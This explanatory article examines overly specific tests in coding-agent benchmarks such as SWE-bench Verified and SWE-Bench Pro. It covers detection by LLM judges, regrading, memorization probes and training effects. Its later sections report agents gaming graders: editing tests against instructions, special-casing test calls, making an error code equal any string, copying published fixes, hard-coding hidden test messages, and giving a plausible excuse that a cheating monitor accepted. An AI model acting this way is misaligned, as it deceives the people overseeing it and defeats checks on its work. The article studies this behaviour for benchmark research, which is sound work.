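Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks already known to be faulty or sound. The faulty tasks were the 112 discarded SWE-bench tasks with clear issues but objectionable tests, and 75 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that a separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, had repaired because their tests were too narrow. The sound tasks were 157 from SWE-bench Verified. For each of these, all three annotators had approved the tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had resolved the task, with noticeably different code. A submission is one agent's full set of fixes, which its makers sent to the public leaderboard.

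They developed the judges' instructions on 138 of these tasks and then ran the finished version once on the other 206. This guards against instructions that work only on the tasks used to write them.

| | Faulty tasks flagged | Sound tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 100 of 112 (89%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 100 of 112 (89%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 105 of 112 (94%) | 17 of 94 (18%) |

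Requiring the models to agree removes most of GPT-6.1 Sol's false alarms, but on these tasks Claude Opus 5.5 alone would have done just as well. Most of the faulty tasks could also be caught without the detailed instructions. On the 138 development tasks, a single paragraph that named the four scores without defining them caught 72% of the faulty tasks, compared with 81% for the full instructions.

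The judges caught 97% of the faulty SWE-bench tasks but only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro. The longer descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro state many names and messages, which makes a missing one harder to find.

These are good results, but the validation tasks are clear positives and clear negatives. The judges agreed with each other less on the whole of SWE-bench Verified, where their Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.61, compared with 0.82 on the 206 validation tasks. Nobody has measured how accurate the judges are on borderline tasks.

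A judge can also flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. Aggarwal and Hu cite Jongwon Park's Task Verification Bench, which found that counting every flagged faulty task as a success can overstate a program's detection rate by up to 54 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu calculated their own 89% figure this way.

### How many tasks the judges flag

The judges flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). Two thirds of the flagged tasks in Verified received a score of 3, which usually indicates the less serious kind of fault. In SWE-Bench Pro, 45% of the flagged tasks received a 4.

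The true share of faulty tasks in Verified may be somewhat lower than 23%, because some flags are false. If the judges catch 97% of faulty tasks and wrongly flag 4% of sound ones, 117 flags imply that about 21% of tasks are faulty. But the 4% comes from only 94 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval extends to 10%, which would lower the share of faulty tasks to about 15%. This range is consistent with OpenAI's February audit, which found faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks.

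The SWE-Bench Pro figure can't be corrected this way, because Aggarwal and Hu had no set of sound tasks to test the judges on. Their 35% is slightly above the 34.1% that engineers judged broken in OpenAI's July audit, even though the engineers also counted tests that check too little. The stricter standard or false flags could explain this.

### Where the failures fall

On average, the top 30 submissions resolved 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the others. An average submission therefore fails about 81 flagged tasks and 46 others:

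117 × 0.69 ≈ 81

383 × 0.12 ≈ 46

81 ÷ (81 + 46) ≈ 64%

The flagged tasks, 23% of the total, account for 2,434 of the 3,838 failures (63%).

This doesn't mean that 64% of the failures are unfair. Larger changes are harder to make and more likely to have overly specific tests, so we would expect agents to fail flagged tasks more often even if every grade were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore compared tasks that OpenAI's annotators had given similar time estimates.

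| Estimated time | Share of tasks flagged | Flagged tasks resolved | Other tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 58% | 16% | 68% |

Agents do much worse on the flagged tasks in every row. If they had resolved flagged tasks as often as other tasks with the same time estimate, the average submission would have failed about 20 flagged tasks instead of 81. Estimated difficulty therefore explains only a small part of the gap. But the time estimates are rough, and the judges might be flagging tasks because of some other feature that makes them hard. Finding out whether the failed fixes were correct required grading them again with fairer tests.

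### Loosening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the flagged tests to remove only the requirements that the description doesn't specify. The model received the reference fix and the judges' explanations, but none of the agents' fixes, so it couldn't adjust a test to let a particular fix pass. It could also decline to make changes.

In pylint-4661, for example, the user asks for Pylint to store its data in a folder under `~/.local/share/` instead of in `~/.pylint.d`. The original test requires a cache folder in a different location. The new test accepts any absolute path that contains Pylint's name, unless it is the old folder or is directly in the user's home folder.

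A rewritten test had to pass three checks:

- At least one FAIL_TO_PASS test must still fail on the unrepaired code.
- The reference fix must pass every test.
- The agents' fixes that passed the original tests must still pass.

The model produced valid changes for 93 tasks and returned no changes for 15 others, with the explanation that the tests matched the description. Aggarwal and Hu regraded only fixes that had failed a FAIL_TO_PASS test but passed every PASS_TO_PASS test, because a fix that broke existing behaviour would have had other problems. The remaining nine flagged tasks had no such fixes.

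That left 2,186 failed fixes, of which 1,331 (61%; 95% confidence interval 52–69%) passed the loosened tests. The 61% includes 15 tasks whose tests the model declined to change, with all their fixes counted as failures. Without those tasks, 72% of the fixes passed.

Any test will accept more fixes if you remove some of its requirements, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. They told the model that the tests were fine but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway. This time, 120 of the 417 fixes that had previously failed passed (29%).

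Most of those 120 passes were probably false acceptances. Five tasks account for 96 of them, and Aggarwal and Hu read a few of the fixes from each. In four of those tasks, the fixes they read repaired the case in the issue but missed a related case that the removed requirement had covered. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of the fixes that had failed passed once the requirements were removed.

The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the rejected fixes on flagged tasks were correct. The gap narrows but remains among tasks that agents found similarly hard. On tasks that at least one submission but no more than half had resolved, the loosened tests accepted 72% of the regraded fixes for flagged tasks and 42% for the others.

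Aggarwal and Hu also ran a comparison in which they withheld the judges' explanations and let the model decide whether to change anything. It declined to change the tests for any of the 79 unflagged tasks. It loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks, and 49% of all the failed fixes on flagged tasks then passed. This comparison is less convincing than the forced one, which gave the model no choice, even though its result looks stronger. The model was also one of the judges, so its decisions partly repeat its earlier verdicts.

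### What the agents' scores might have been

If every newly passing fix counted as a success, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks (about 7 to 12 percentage points), with a median gain of 45 tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu call these gains upper bounds because a fix can pass the loosened tests and still be wrong. Their checks ensure that a loosened test still detects the original bug, but not that it enforces every requirement in the issue. For example, the loosened test for pylint-4661 would accept a fix that stores data in `/tmp/pylint`, which doesn't follow the standard named in the issue.

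The forced comparison allows a rough correction. Suppose all the fixes in that comparison were wrong, and the loosened tests for flagged tasks also accept 29% of wrong fixes. If a share *c* of the failed fixes on flagged tasks is correct, then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.29 = 0.61

which gives *c* ≈ 0.45. The average gain would then be about 33 tasks rather than 44, or nearly 7 percentage points. The 29% is itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13–45%, and the corresponding gains range from about 21 to 40 tasks. Even the low end is larger than many of the differences that people use to compare agents.

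The upper bound applies only to the fixes that Aggarwal and Hu regraded. They left out the 87 tasks that only one judge flagged, and some of their tests may reject correct fixes too. They also didn't look for wrong fixes that the original tests accepted. Rejecting those would lower the scores, so the new totals are not corrected scores.

These gains also don't carry over to newer models. The 30 submissions had resolved 71–79% of the benchmark, leaving many failed fixes to regrade. Anthropic's Mythos resolved 93.9% and failed only about 30 tasks, fewer than the smallest of these gains.

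### Tracing names and paths

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) describes a program that analyses the test code rather than judging whether a reasonable fix might fail. It traces every name, file path and literal value that each graded test depends on, then flags those that the description doesn't state and a solver couldn't infer. Ding calls this fault a specification-oracle gap, where the oracle is whatever decides if an answer is correct, in this case the tests. On examples held out from its development, 89.2% of the program's reports were right, and it found 92.9% of the real cases.

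Ding's main results come from *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of 98 tasks, called milestones, from seven projects in five programming languages. Each milestone is a stage in a project's development and may build on earlier ones. The descriptions average 1,348 words, far longer than a typical SWE-bench issue, but the developers' changes affect an average of 27 files per milestone. In 25 milestones, at least one test still depends on a name or path that the solver has no good way to know.

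One such name can cause many tests to fail. In compiled languages, the compiler must translate a whole group of files before any test in the group can run. If one test refers to a function that doesn't exist, compilation stops and none of the tests run, even if the rest of the solution is correct. Similarly, a missing `get_annotation` stops Python from loading a test file in pylint-4551. When Ding removed a single hidden name from the developers' own solution, the tests in the affected group failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases.

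Across 35 published runs of the benchmark, groups with an unstated dependency failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. Agents passed the other 19.4% of the time, so they sometimes produced names that Ding's program had classified as impossible to infer. Ding found that the affected tests favour agents that reproduce the original project's names.

In four other benchmarks, how often the fault occurred seemed to depend on how people had built the tasks. It affected a third or more of the tasks whose descriptions were release notes or summaries written by a language model, but almost none of those that somebody had screened or written to match their tests.

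The second finding may seem to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's result, since their judges flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had screened. The difference is probably partly because the judges consider more kinds of fault, including tests that check behaviour nobody requested. This is the fault in django-13794, where the solver doesn't need to guess a name or path.

### Why ranks can change while the ranking holds

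Ding reports that removing the affected tests leaves the ranking on SWE-Milestone largely unchanged. In Aggarwal and Hu's regrading, 28 of the 30 submissions change rank, by up to ten places. Both results can be right because the studies use different benchmarks, measure different things and handle faulty tests differently.

When scores are close, counting rank changes makes a small disturbance look large. Only 43 tasks separate the first of the 30 submissions from the last, or about 1.5 tasks per place. The gains differ by up to 27 tasks, which is enough for many submissions to change places. A submission that used GPT-5.2 gains 60 tasks and rises from 23rd to 14th, while JoyCode gains 33 and falls from 14th to 24th.

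The overall order stays mostly the same, though. The original top five all stay in the top seven, and 22 of the 30 submissions move by four places or fewer. The correlation between the old and new scores is about 0.88. Every submission gains at least 33 tasks, and this shared gain raises all the scores without affecting rank.

Removing tasks with faulty tests also affects scores differently from crediting the correct fixes those tests rejected. Suppose agents A and B each resolve 300 of the 383 unflagged tasks, while A resolves 50 of the flagged tasks and B resolves 30. A leads by 350 to 330. If we remove the flagged tasks, the agents tie at 300. If we instead loosen the tests, and A gains 35 tasks while B gains 60, B leads by 390 to 385. B gains more because the original tests rejected more of its correct fixes, which we can't see if we remove the tasks.

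Overly specific tests therefore seem to distort agents' scores more than their broad ranking. A leaderboard with such tests can still separate strong agents from weak ones, but a lead of a few tasks is weak evidence that one agent is better. The effect on particular projects can be larger, since Ding found that the affected tests shift scores within individual codebases.

### What it costs to look

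Human annotation costs about $100 and takes about an hour per task, according to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, which also presents a program for labelling tasks automatically. Aggarwal and Hu paid $94 for their two language-model judges to rate 1,343 tasks, or 7 cents per task. All the language-model calls in their study, including those that loosened the tests, cost $138, not counting the computers that ran the tests.

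Oliva and colleagues give an even lower figure for SPICE, $5.10 per 1,000 tasks, which is probably too low. They report that SPICE typically sends 75,000 tokens (pieces of text) to a model to rate one set of tests, but in their cost table they assume 9,486 for both ratings together. Even if the true cost is ten times higher, it is far below the $100,000 they estimate for human labels.

Automatic checking is cheap enough to cover every task in a benchmark, which human reviewers rarely do. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) already uses an automatic quality filter when collecting new tasks and calibrates it against human-verified labels. But the savings shrink if people still have to decide which flags are right.

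A sensible compromise is for people to review any task that at least one judge flags. In SWE-bench Verified, that is 204 of the 500 tasks. At $100 each, reviewing them would cost about $20,000, compared with $50,000 for the full set. On Aggarwal and Hu's validation tasks, this rule would have sent at least 94% of the faulty tasks and at least 18% of the sound ones to a reviewer, but a reviewer with access to the codebase could check whether the project's conventions settle the detail in question.

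## Is it gaming to match a requirement the task never stated?

In pylint-4661, an agent can do what the user asked or pass the hidden tests, but not both. The user wanted Pylint to store its data under `~/.local/share/`, following the XDG specification, a convention for where Linux programs keep their files. The hidden test requires the data to be in the cache directory, normally `~/.cache/pylint`.

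None of the 30 leading submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied passed this test, but all 30 passed the loosened version, which accepts almost any folder named after Pylint. The fix that Aggarwal and Hu describe puts the data in `~/.local/share/pylint`, where the user wanted it, but SWE-bench grades it as a failure.

Pylint's developers had a decent reason to choose the cache directory, because the folder holds saved results from earlier runs and little is lost if a cleanup program deletes them. Pylint's *Full changelog* lists the cache directory as the new default, and Pylint (2021) announced it among the highlights of version 2.10, so the missing requirement has been public since August 2021. A model could pass the test by recalling that requirement and ignoring the user's request. The 30 submissions date from 2025 and 2026, so their models were probably trained on these notes, but the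 submissions still didn't use the cache directory.

Whether it is gaming to pass a test by matching an unstated requirement depends on how the agent came to match it and on what we think the task is for.

### Five ways to match a missing requirement

Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent that passes an overly specific test must have inferred the missing detail from the codebase, guessed it, or recalled it from training. An agent with internet access can also look up the published fix. An agent that doesn't know the detail can write code that would satisfy many different tests.

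An agent that infers an unstated requirement from the surrounding code is doing what the user wants and following the project's conventions. If similar functions in a project all raise a `ValueError`, a new one should too, whether or not the issue mentions it. If the agent guesses instead, its guess serves the user about as well as any other reasonable choice, but the score then depends partly on luck.

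Recall can also help the user, because code that uses the name a project later adopted will keep working after an upgrade. Recall is less useful to the people who run the benchmark, who want to know how an agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet. The interests of these two groups differ more when an agent copies a published fix. Someone with a broken program would be glad to learn that a fix already exists, and a good engineer checks for one early, but a score based on copied fixes mostly measures how well the agent searches.

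Code that tries to satisfy every possible test usually serves only to raise the score. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which tests required a Django error code to equal two different strings. OpenAI's GPT-5 put the error code inside an object that counts as equal to *any* string, so both checks passed. No Django user would want an error code that behaves this way. Milder versions are harder to judge, since accepting both the old and the new name of a setting is often good engineering.

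An agent might write the parameter name `edit_only` because it guessed the name, remembered it or found it online. The hidden tests would accept it in each case, and the finished code may not show which of these happened.

### What models remember

That parameter comes from django-14725, where the tests require a name that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and OpenAI published part of its reasoning. The model wrote that `edit_only` was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", then that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI concludes that the model had information from Django's release notes, since the parameter first appeared in version 4.1.

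The name alone would be weak evidence, because `edit_only` is a natural choice for a parameter that lets people edit existing records without adding new ones. The version numbers are much stronger evidence, because somebody inventing a name has no reason to wonder when it was introduced. But the model may have learned the name from ordinary Django documentation, such as release notes, without having seen this benchmark task.

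To find out how much models remembered of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three of them: Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Chat. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, reference fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to elicit information about the task from the other model, and could change its questions, that model's instructions or the opening words of that model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

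OpenAI published one strong example for each model, and they show rather different kinds of knowledge:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the ID django-11099. It described the bug and produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames. Knowing what an ID refers to is good evidence that the model had seen the pull request or the benchmark.
- **GPT-5.2** received part of the description of django-11451, which asks Django not to query the database when a username is missing. It produced the exact condition from the reference fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention.
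- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted several lines and a comment from astropy-13236 word for word. However, the reference fix *deletes* those lines, so they were in Astropy's code before the fix. A model could know them from reading Astropy and never have seen the solution.

OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 produced the exact reference fix is slightly too strong. The model reproduced the condition from memory but put the new check at the start of the function, before Django looks for a username under another field name, while the developers put it after that step. With the model's version, logins that pass an email address under its own field name would stop working.

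The probe shows that all three models had memorized material related to some tasks, but not how often they use that material when they solve a task. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks had strong contamination.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar probe with human experts, who revealed each issue piece by piece and checked whether the model supplied details they hadn't given it. The paper reports clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of tasks for every model, but this includes naming the right file or function, which someone who knows Django well could often do. In more than 18% of tasks, the model recalled part of the fix or part of the tests.

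They also measured how much familiar names help agents. Their program showed agents a disguised codebase in which, for example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It translated the agents' commands back before running them, so the bugs and the tests stayed the same. Resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points for three models. Rewording the issue had little or no effect.

A drop like this could mean that odd names make code harder to understand. To check, Chen and colleagues used 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with the original code and with a version that combined renaming with other disguises. This suggests that the disguises don't make the tasks harder, but the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, the model lost about a quarter of its passes under the same combination. A proportional loss here would be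 four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

Familiarity with a codebase can also help an agent without giving it the answer. On django-11999, an agent needed 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, but it submitted the same fix. The original names had helped it find its way around the code, and a long-time Django developer has a similar advantage.

Models differ widely in how much code they reproduce. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents build whole programs from a specification and measures the share of 12-token sequences in an agent's code that also appear in the original project. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% on 30 tasks and 75% on 13. Claude Sonnet 5 exceeded 50% on two tasks, and eight other models never did. Evidence that one model remembers solutions is therefore a poor guide to whether another does, even when both come from the same company.

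### Looking up the published fix

An agent with internet access can copy a published solution without having memorized it. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of those tasks and failed the other 114.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found something similar in its own 2026 audit, which Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, without seeing which had passed, and classified whether each had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of the attempts, the model found the merged pull request or the repaired file online. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's saved history, which the benchmark's designers had left in the software environment. The agent classified 63%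 of the successful solutions as retrieved. Jain gives no error rate for the agent, so we should treat this figure as approximate.

Jain then removed the project history and restricted internet access.

| | Original score | Score with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% |

If 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's passes used a published fix, those passes cover about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 percentage points. It could apparently still solve about three quarters of those tasks. Dan and colleagues found a similar share, 237 of 351, or about two thirds. In both studies, then, agents often looked up answers they didn't need, though some of the remaining passes may depend on recall.

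Some of these searches began in an ordinary way. In one task, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq, but its copy already had the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had solved the problem and went looking for the solution, as many engineers would. It is much harder to defend another agent, which obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the exact error message they expected.

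### How many passes need explaining?

Simple arithmetic shows that models do pass a fair number of faulty tasks. The highest score that OpenAI mentions in its July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 public tasks. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, which leaves 531 sound ones. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones:

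587 − 531 = 56

Weak tests can explain some of these passes. The agent-assisted review attributed about 30 of the broken tasks to tests that check too little, and an incomplete fix could pass those. The human engineers found more broken tasks, 249, but also blamed weak tests more often, in about 69 tasks. If the model passed every task with weak tests, the number of remaining passes is at least

587 − 531 − 30 = 26 (agent-assisted review)

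587 − 482 − 69 = 36 (human engineers)

These are minimums, because the model probably failed some sound tasks too. If it solved 90% of the 531 sound tasks, it must have passed about 109 broken ones, or 79 excluding those with weak tests. The 79 is a little rough because some tasks have more than one fault.

These 26 or 36 cases aren't necessarily cheating, since a test that rejects half of all correct fixes still accepts the other half. The arithmetic shows that some "broken" tasks can be solved and that top scores depend partly on matching requirements the tasks failed to state properly, but it doesn't show how the model matched them.

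### Tests that are impossible on purpose

The test for Pylint-4661 accidentally contradicts its issue. Zhong and colleagues created such contradictions deliberately to see when agents prioritize passing the tests over following the description.

The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, the model changed the expected result of a single check, so that a test might require 5 where the correct answer is 4. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original check and added a second one that contradicted it. The researchers kept an altered task only if both the reference fix and the unrepaired code failed, which left 349 tasks in each version.

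Unlike in SWE-bench, the agents could see and edit the tests. Their instructions were to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and to leave the tests unchanged. Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a test's input, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call.

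These agents had a choice because they could see the contradiction and their instructions told them what to do about it. An agent working on pylint-4661 sees only the issue and has no reason to suspect that the test conflicts with it. If it does have doubts, SWE-bench gives no credit for raising them.

Giving agents a way to raise doubts can greatly reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a conflicting task by asking for human help, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. GPT-5's cheating also depended on the prompt. On a set of shorter programming problems, it cheated in 92% of conflicting tasks under a loosely worded prompt and in 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests.

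When the researchers hid the tests, agents almost never passed. They couldn't have memorized the tests, because Claude Sonnet 4 had only just altered them. When agents can neither remember nor see a test that contradicts the description, they rarely satisfy it. So if a model regularly passed pylint-4661, it would most likely be remembering the answer or looking it up. The comparison with pylint-4661 is imperfect because the altered results were arbitrary, whereas a cache directory is a reasonable choice that somebody might make independently.

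### Honest work that looks like a hack

One of Zhong and colleagues' examples suggests that a pass on their altered tasks need not violate the specification, although they say it must. In astropy-14096, a user complains that when a property relies on a missing attribute, the error message wrongly identifies the property as what is missing. The original test requires the message to contain `random_attr`, the name of the missing attribute, and the added test requires it to contain `prop`, the name of the property.

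Because these checks look for text anywhere in the message, an error such as "no attribute 'random_attr', needed by 'prop'" would pass both. It shows the user what is missing and where the program needed it, which is arguably better than the reference fix, but the benchmark would count it as cheating.

The one-off tasks inherit a different weakness from SWE-bench Verified. In django-16667, the test requires the value `"0-0-0"`, but the issue never specifies what to return. Suppose someone altered the test to require `"0-0-1"`. The reference fix and the unrepaired code would both fail the test, so the task would pass the researchers' checks. But an agent that returned `"0-0-1"` wouldn't be contradicting the user, who expressed no preference. Some of the 349 tasks are probably like this, though far too few to explain a rate of 76%.

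When the tests were hidden, few attempts passed, and most of those that did came from agents that had made their solutions more general to allow for unexpected tests. An agent could write such code to match what it guesses the grader checks or as sensible preparation for unusual inputs, and the code may look the same either way.

The agent's explanation doesn't always help identify gaming either. In one task, a user asked Django to replace the outdated setting `db` with `database`. The altered test required `db` to take precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and said it was preserving backward compatibility. A second model monitoring for cheating accepted this explanation, although preferring the old setting defeats the purpose of the request. On the SWE-bench tasks, such monitors caught 42% to 65% of the passes that the researchers counted as cheating.

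Treating every pass on an overly specific test as suspicious would be even less reliable. On average, the 30 leading submissions resolved about 36 of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged. Agents often just make the same choice as the developers. Some may also remember the developers' choice, but a pass alone isn't evidence that they do.

Researchers sometimes look for hacks by running extra tests that the agent hasn't seen, because code written to fit the visible tests should fail the new ones. But an honest fix with a bug will also fail them, and so will a correct fix if the extra tests are overly specific. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared such tests with a language-model judge on programming problems that agents could easily cheat on. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests added very little.

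### Expertise, a hack or a faulty task?

Someone might defend recall as expertise. We admire engineers who know a library's interface by heart, and we let them use that knowledge in interviews. This defence works fairly well for django-14725, because the user gets a useful feature under the name that Django's developers chose, and the agent still had to write the code.

But an engineer who worked on that issue when it was open couldn't have known the name, because the developers hadn't chosen it yet. The model learned it from material produced later. An agent fixing a bug that is still open has no such knowledge, so a pass that depends on it is a poor predictor of how the agent will perform in real use. Knowing Astropy's existing code is different, since an engineer at the time could have known it too.

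The defence is weaker for Pylint-4661, because an agent that remembers the cache directory and uses it has overruled a clear request. An expert who knew of a better location would mention it, or follow the request and note the alternative.

The opposite view is that a pass is a hack if it depends on knowledge of the grader, however good the code is. The organizers of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, come close to this. They define reward hacking as exploiting a loophole to pass "without demonstrating the capability the task was intended to measure". Under their rules, an agent that finds a solution online scores zero. They use "cheating" only for people who alter the benchmark or give their agent information about specific tasks. Endor Labs, a security company, goes further and counts recall from training as cheating by the agent.

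This view works for the clearest cases, since nobody would write an error code that equals every string unless a test required it. But it works poorly for django-14725. GPT-5.2 did mention hidden tests, yet the new parameter needed a name, and the model might well have chosen `edit_only` even if nobody had planned to test it. Developers also think about tests all the time, so mentioning them isn't enough to show that the grader changed what the agent wrote.

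Recall also doesn't seem like cheating, because a model doesn't choose what its developers put in its training data, though it can choose whether to search for a solution, edit a test or ignore an instruction. If recall makes a score misleading, it makes sense to discount the score.

A third answer is that the task is at fault. This is clearly true of pylint-4661, where the benchmark fails an agent for doing what the user asked. But a faulty task doesn't excuse everything an agent might do. The tasks in ImpossibleBench are faulty by design, and an agent that edits the tests despite instructions not to has still done something wrong.

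Much of the disagreement comes from using "gaming" for two different judgements. One is whether passing the tests is good evidence that the agent can fix new bugs, and the other is whether the agent did what the user wanted.

| How the agent passed | Good evidence of ability? | Did what the user wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the project's conventions | Yes | Yes |
| Remembered `edit_only` in django-14725 | Partly, since it still had to write the feature | Yes |
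| Remembered the cache directory in pylint-4661 | Very little | No |
| Copied a published fix | Very little | Usually |
| Made an error code equal to any string | No | No |

It seems best to reserve "gaming" for agents that depart from what the user wanted in order to satisfy a grader, or that break a rule they know about. By this standard, remembering `edit_only` isn't gaming, although it makes the score less informative. Copying a published fix is gaming if the rules forbid it. If they don't, as Jain notes, access to the internet and a project's history can be a legitimate part of the work, and the people running the benchmark have to decide what they want to measure.

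### Telling recall from a good guess

Researchers could test whether a model remembered `edit_only` or guessed it by renaming the parameter in both the reference fix and the hidden tests, for instance to `update_only`, and leaving the issue unchanged. A model that guesses should pass the two versions about equally often if the names are equally natural. A model that remembers Django's interface will keep writing `edit_only` and fail the renamed version.

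Finding an equally natural name is difficult. Researchers could ask developers who don't know Django to name the parameter, then pick a replacement that those developers suggest about as often as the original. Researchers could also use a model trained before the pull request existed, since it can't have memorized the name.

Chen and colleagues' disguised codebases don't provide this test. Their program takes the names it replaces from the existing code, so it doesn't replace names that only the fix introduces. Their results show how much agents rely on familiar surrounding code, but not whether agents remember the missing requirement.

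Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models for the unstated detail, with and without access to the codebase, and comparing models released at different times. If a model gets the detail right only when it can read the code, it probably inferred the detail from the code. If it gets the detail right from the issue alone, it either guessed or remembered, and comparing it with older models can help show which.

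For pylint-4661, researchers could change the hidden test to require the folder the user named. An agent that followed the issue would then pass. If an agent still chose the cache directory, it would be putting its memory of Pylint ahead of the user's request, even though that choice would now fail the test.

Researchers could test whether the grader influenced the code by giving an agent the same task twice and changing only what they tell it about grading. In one prompt they might mention hidden tests, and in the other they might say that a maintainer will read and use the fix. If the special cases and catch-all values appear only under the first prompt, the agent wrote them for the tests.

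## What does a model learn when it is trained on such tasks?

Overly specific tests mostly waste a model's training. Many correct fixes get no credit, and when one attempt happens to match the hidden requirement, training favours it over equally good work. In the most direct experiment so far, replacing the faulty tasks in a training set raised a model's scores on new tasks by two to three percentage points. Nobody has yet shown whether such tasks also teach models to look for what a grader checks for.

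### How a test result becomes a lesson

Reinforcement learning for coding agents can use SWE-bench's all-or-nothing grading rule as the reward, as *SWE-Master* (2026) does. Training involves too many attempts for people to check each reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the Beam model made over 100 million attempts at its training tasks in four weeks.

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at one task, the tests score them, and the method compares each score with the rest of the group. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the comparison as follows, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

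*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and *A*ᵢ is called its advantage. Training makes the model more likely to repeat attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat those with a negative one, and the effect grows with the size of the advantage.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at pylint-4551. Five draw the correct diagrams, but only one of those names its helper function `get_annotation`, as the test requires. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.33. The attempt that passes gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33 ≈ +2.65, and the other seven, including the four that also draw the correct diagrams, each get (0 − 0.125)/0.33 ≈ −0.38.

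| Attempts | Advantage with a fair test | Advantage with the actual test |
|---|---|---|
| One correct fix with the expected name | +0.77 | +2.65 |
| Four correct fixes with other names | +0.77 | −0.38 |
| Three wrong fixes | −1.29 | −0.38 |

With the actual test, training discourages the four correct fixes that fail it exactly as much as the three wrong ones. The one fix that passes gets more than three times the advantage it would get with a fair test, because fewer attempts pass. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so training also discourages the searching and debugging that led to the four rejected fixes.

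The model still learns something about fixing the bug, because the five correct fixes have an average advantage of +0.23, compared with −0.38 for the wrong ones. That gap of about 0.60 is less than a third of the 2.07 that a fair test would give, and all of it comes from the one correct fix that used the function name the test expects.

If none of the eight attempts uses the name the tests require, every reward and every advantage is 0. The model then learns nothing from the task, even if every fix was correct.

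### Random errors and consistent ones

A grader that rejected correct fixes at random would do a different kind of damage. Rad and colleagues define

*J* = 1 − (false rejection rate) − (false acceptance rate)

and show that the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is *J* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, the test rejects four of the five correct fixes and accepts no wrong ones, so *J* is 0.2, and 0.2/0.33 gives the same gap of 0.60.

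With random errors, though, a different correct fix happens to pass each time. Over many attempts, the model becomes more likely to use every correct approach, and it should reach the same result as it would without the errors, only later. Rad and colleagues calculate that it needs about twice as many training steps when *J* is 0.5. An overly specific test favours the same approach every time, so the model uses the other correct approaches less and less.

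Real training tolerates random errors less well than the theory predicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty graders. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues, a small model trained on Python problems scored 20.8 with correct rewards. When *J* was 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances. Results also differ between models. When Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, one Qwen model's score fell by only about four percentage points, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

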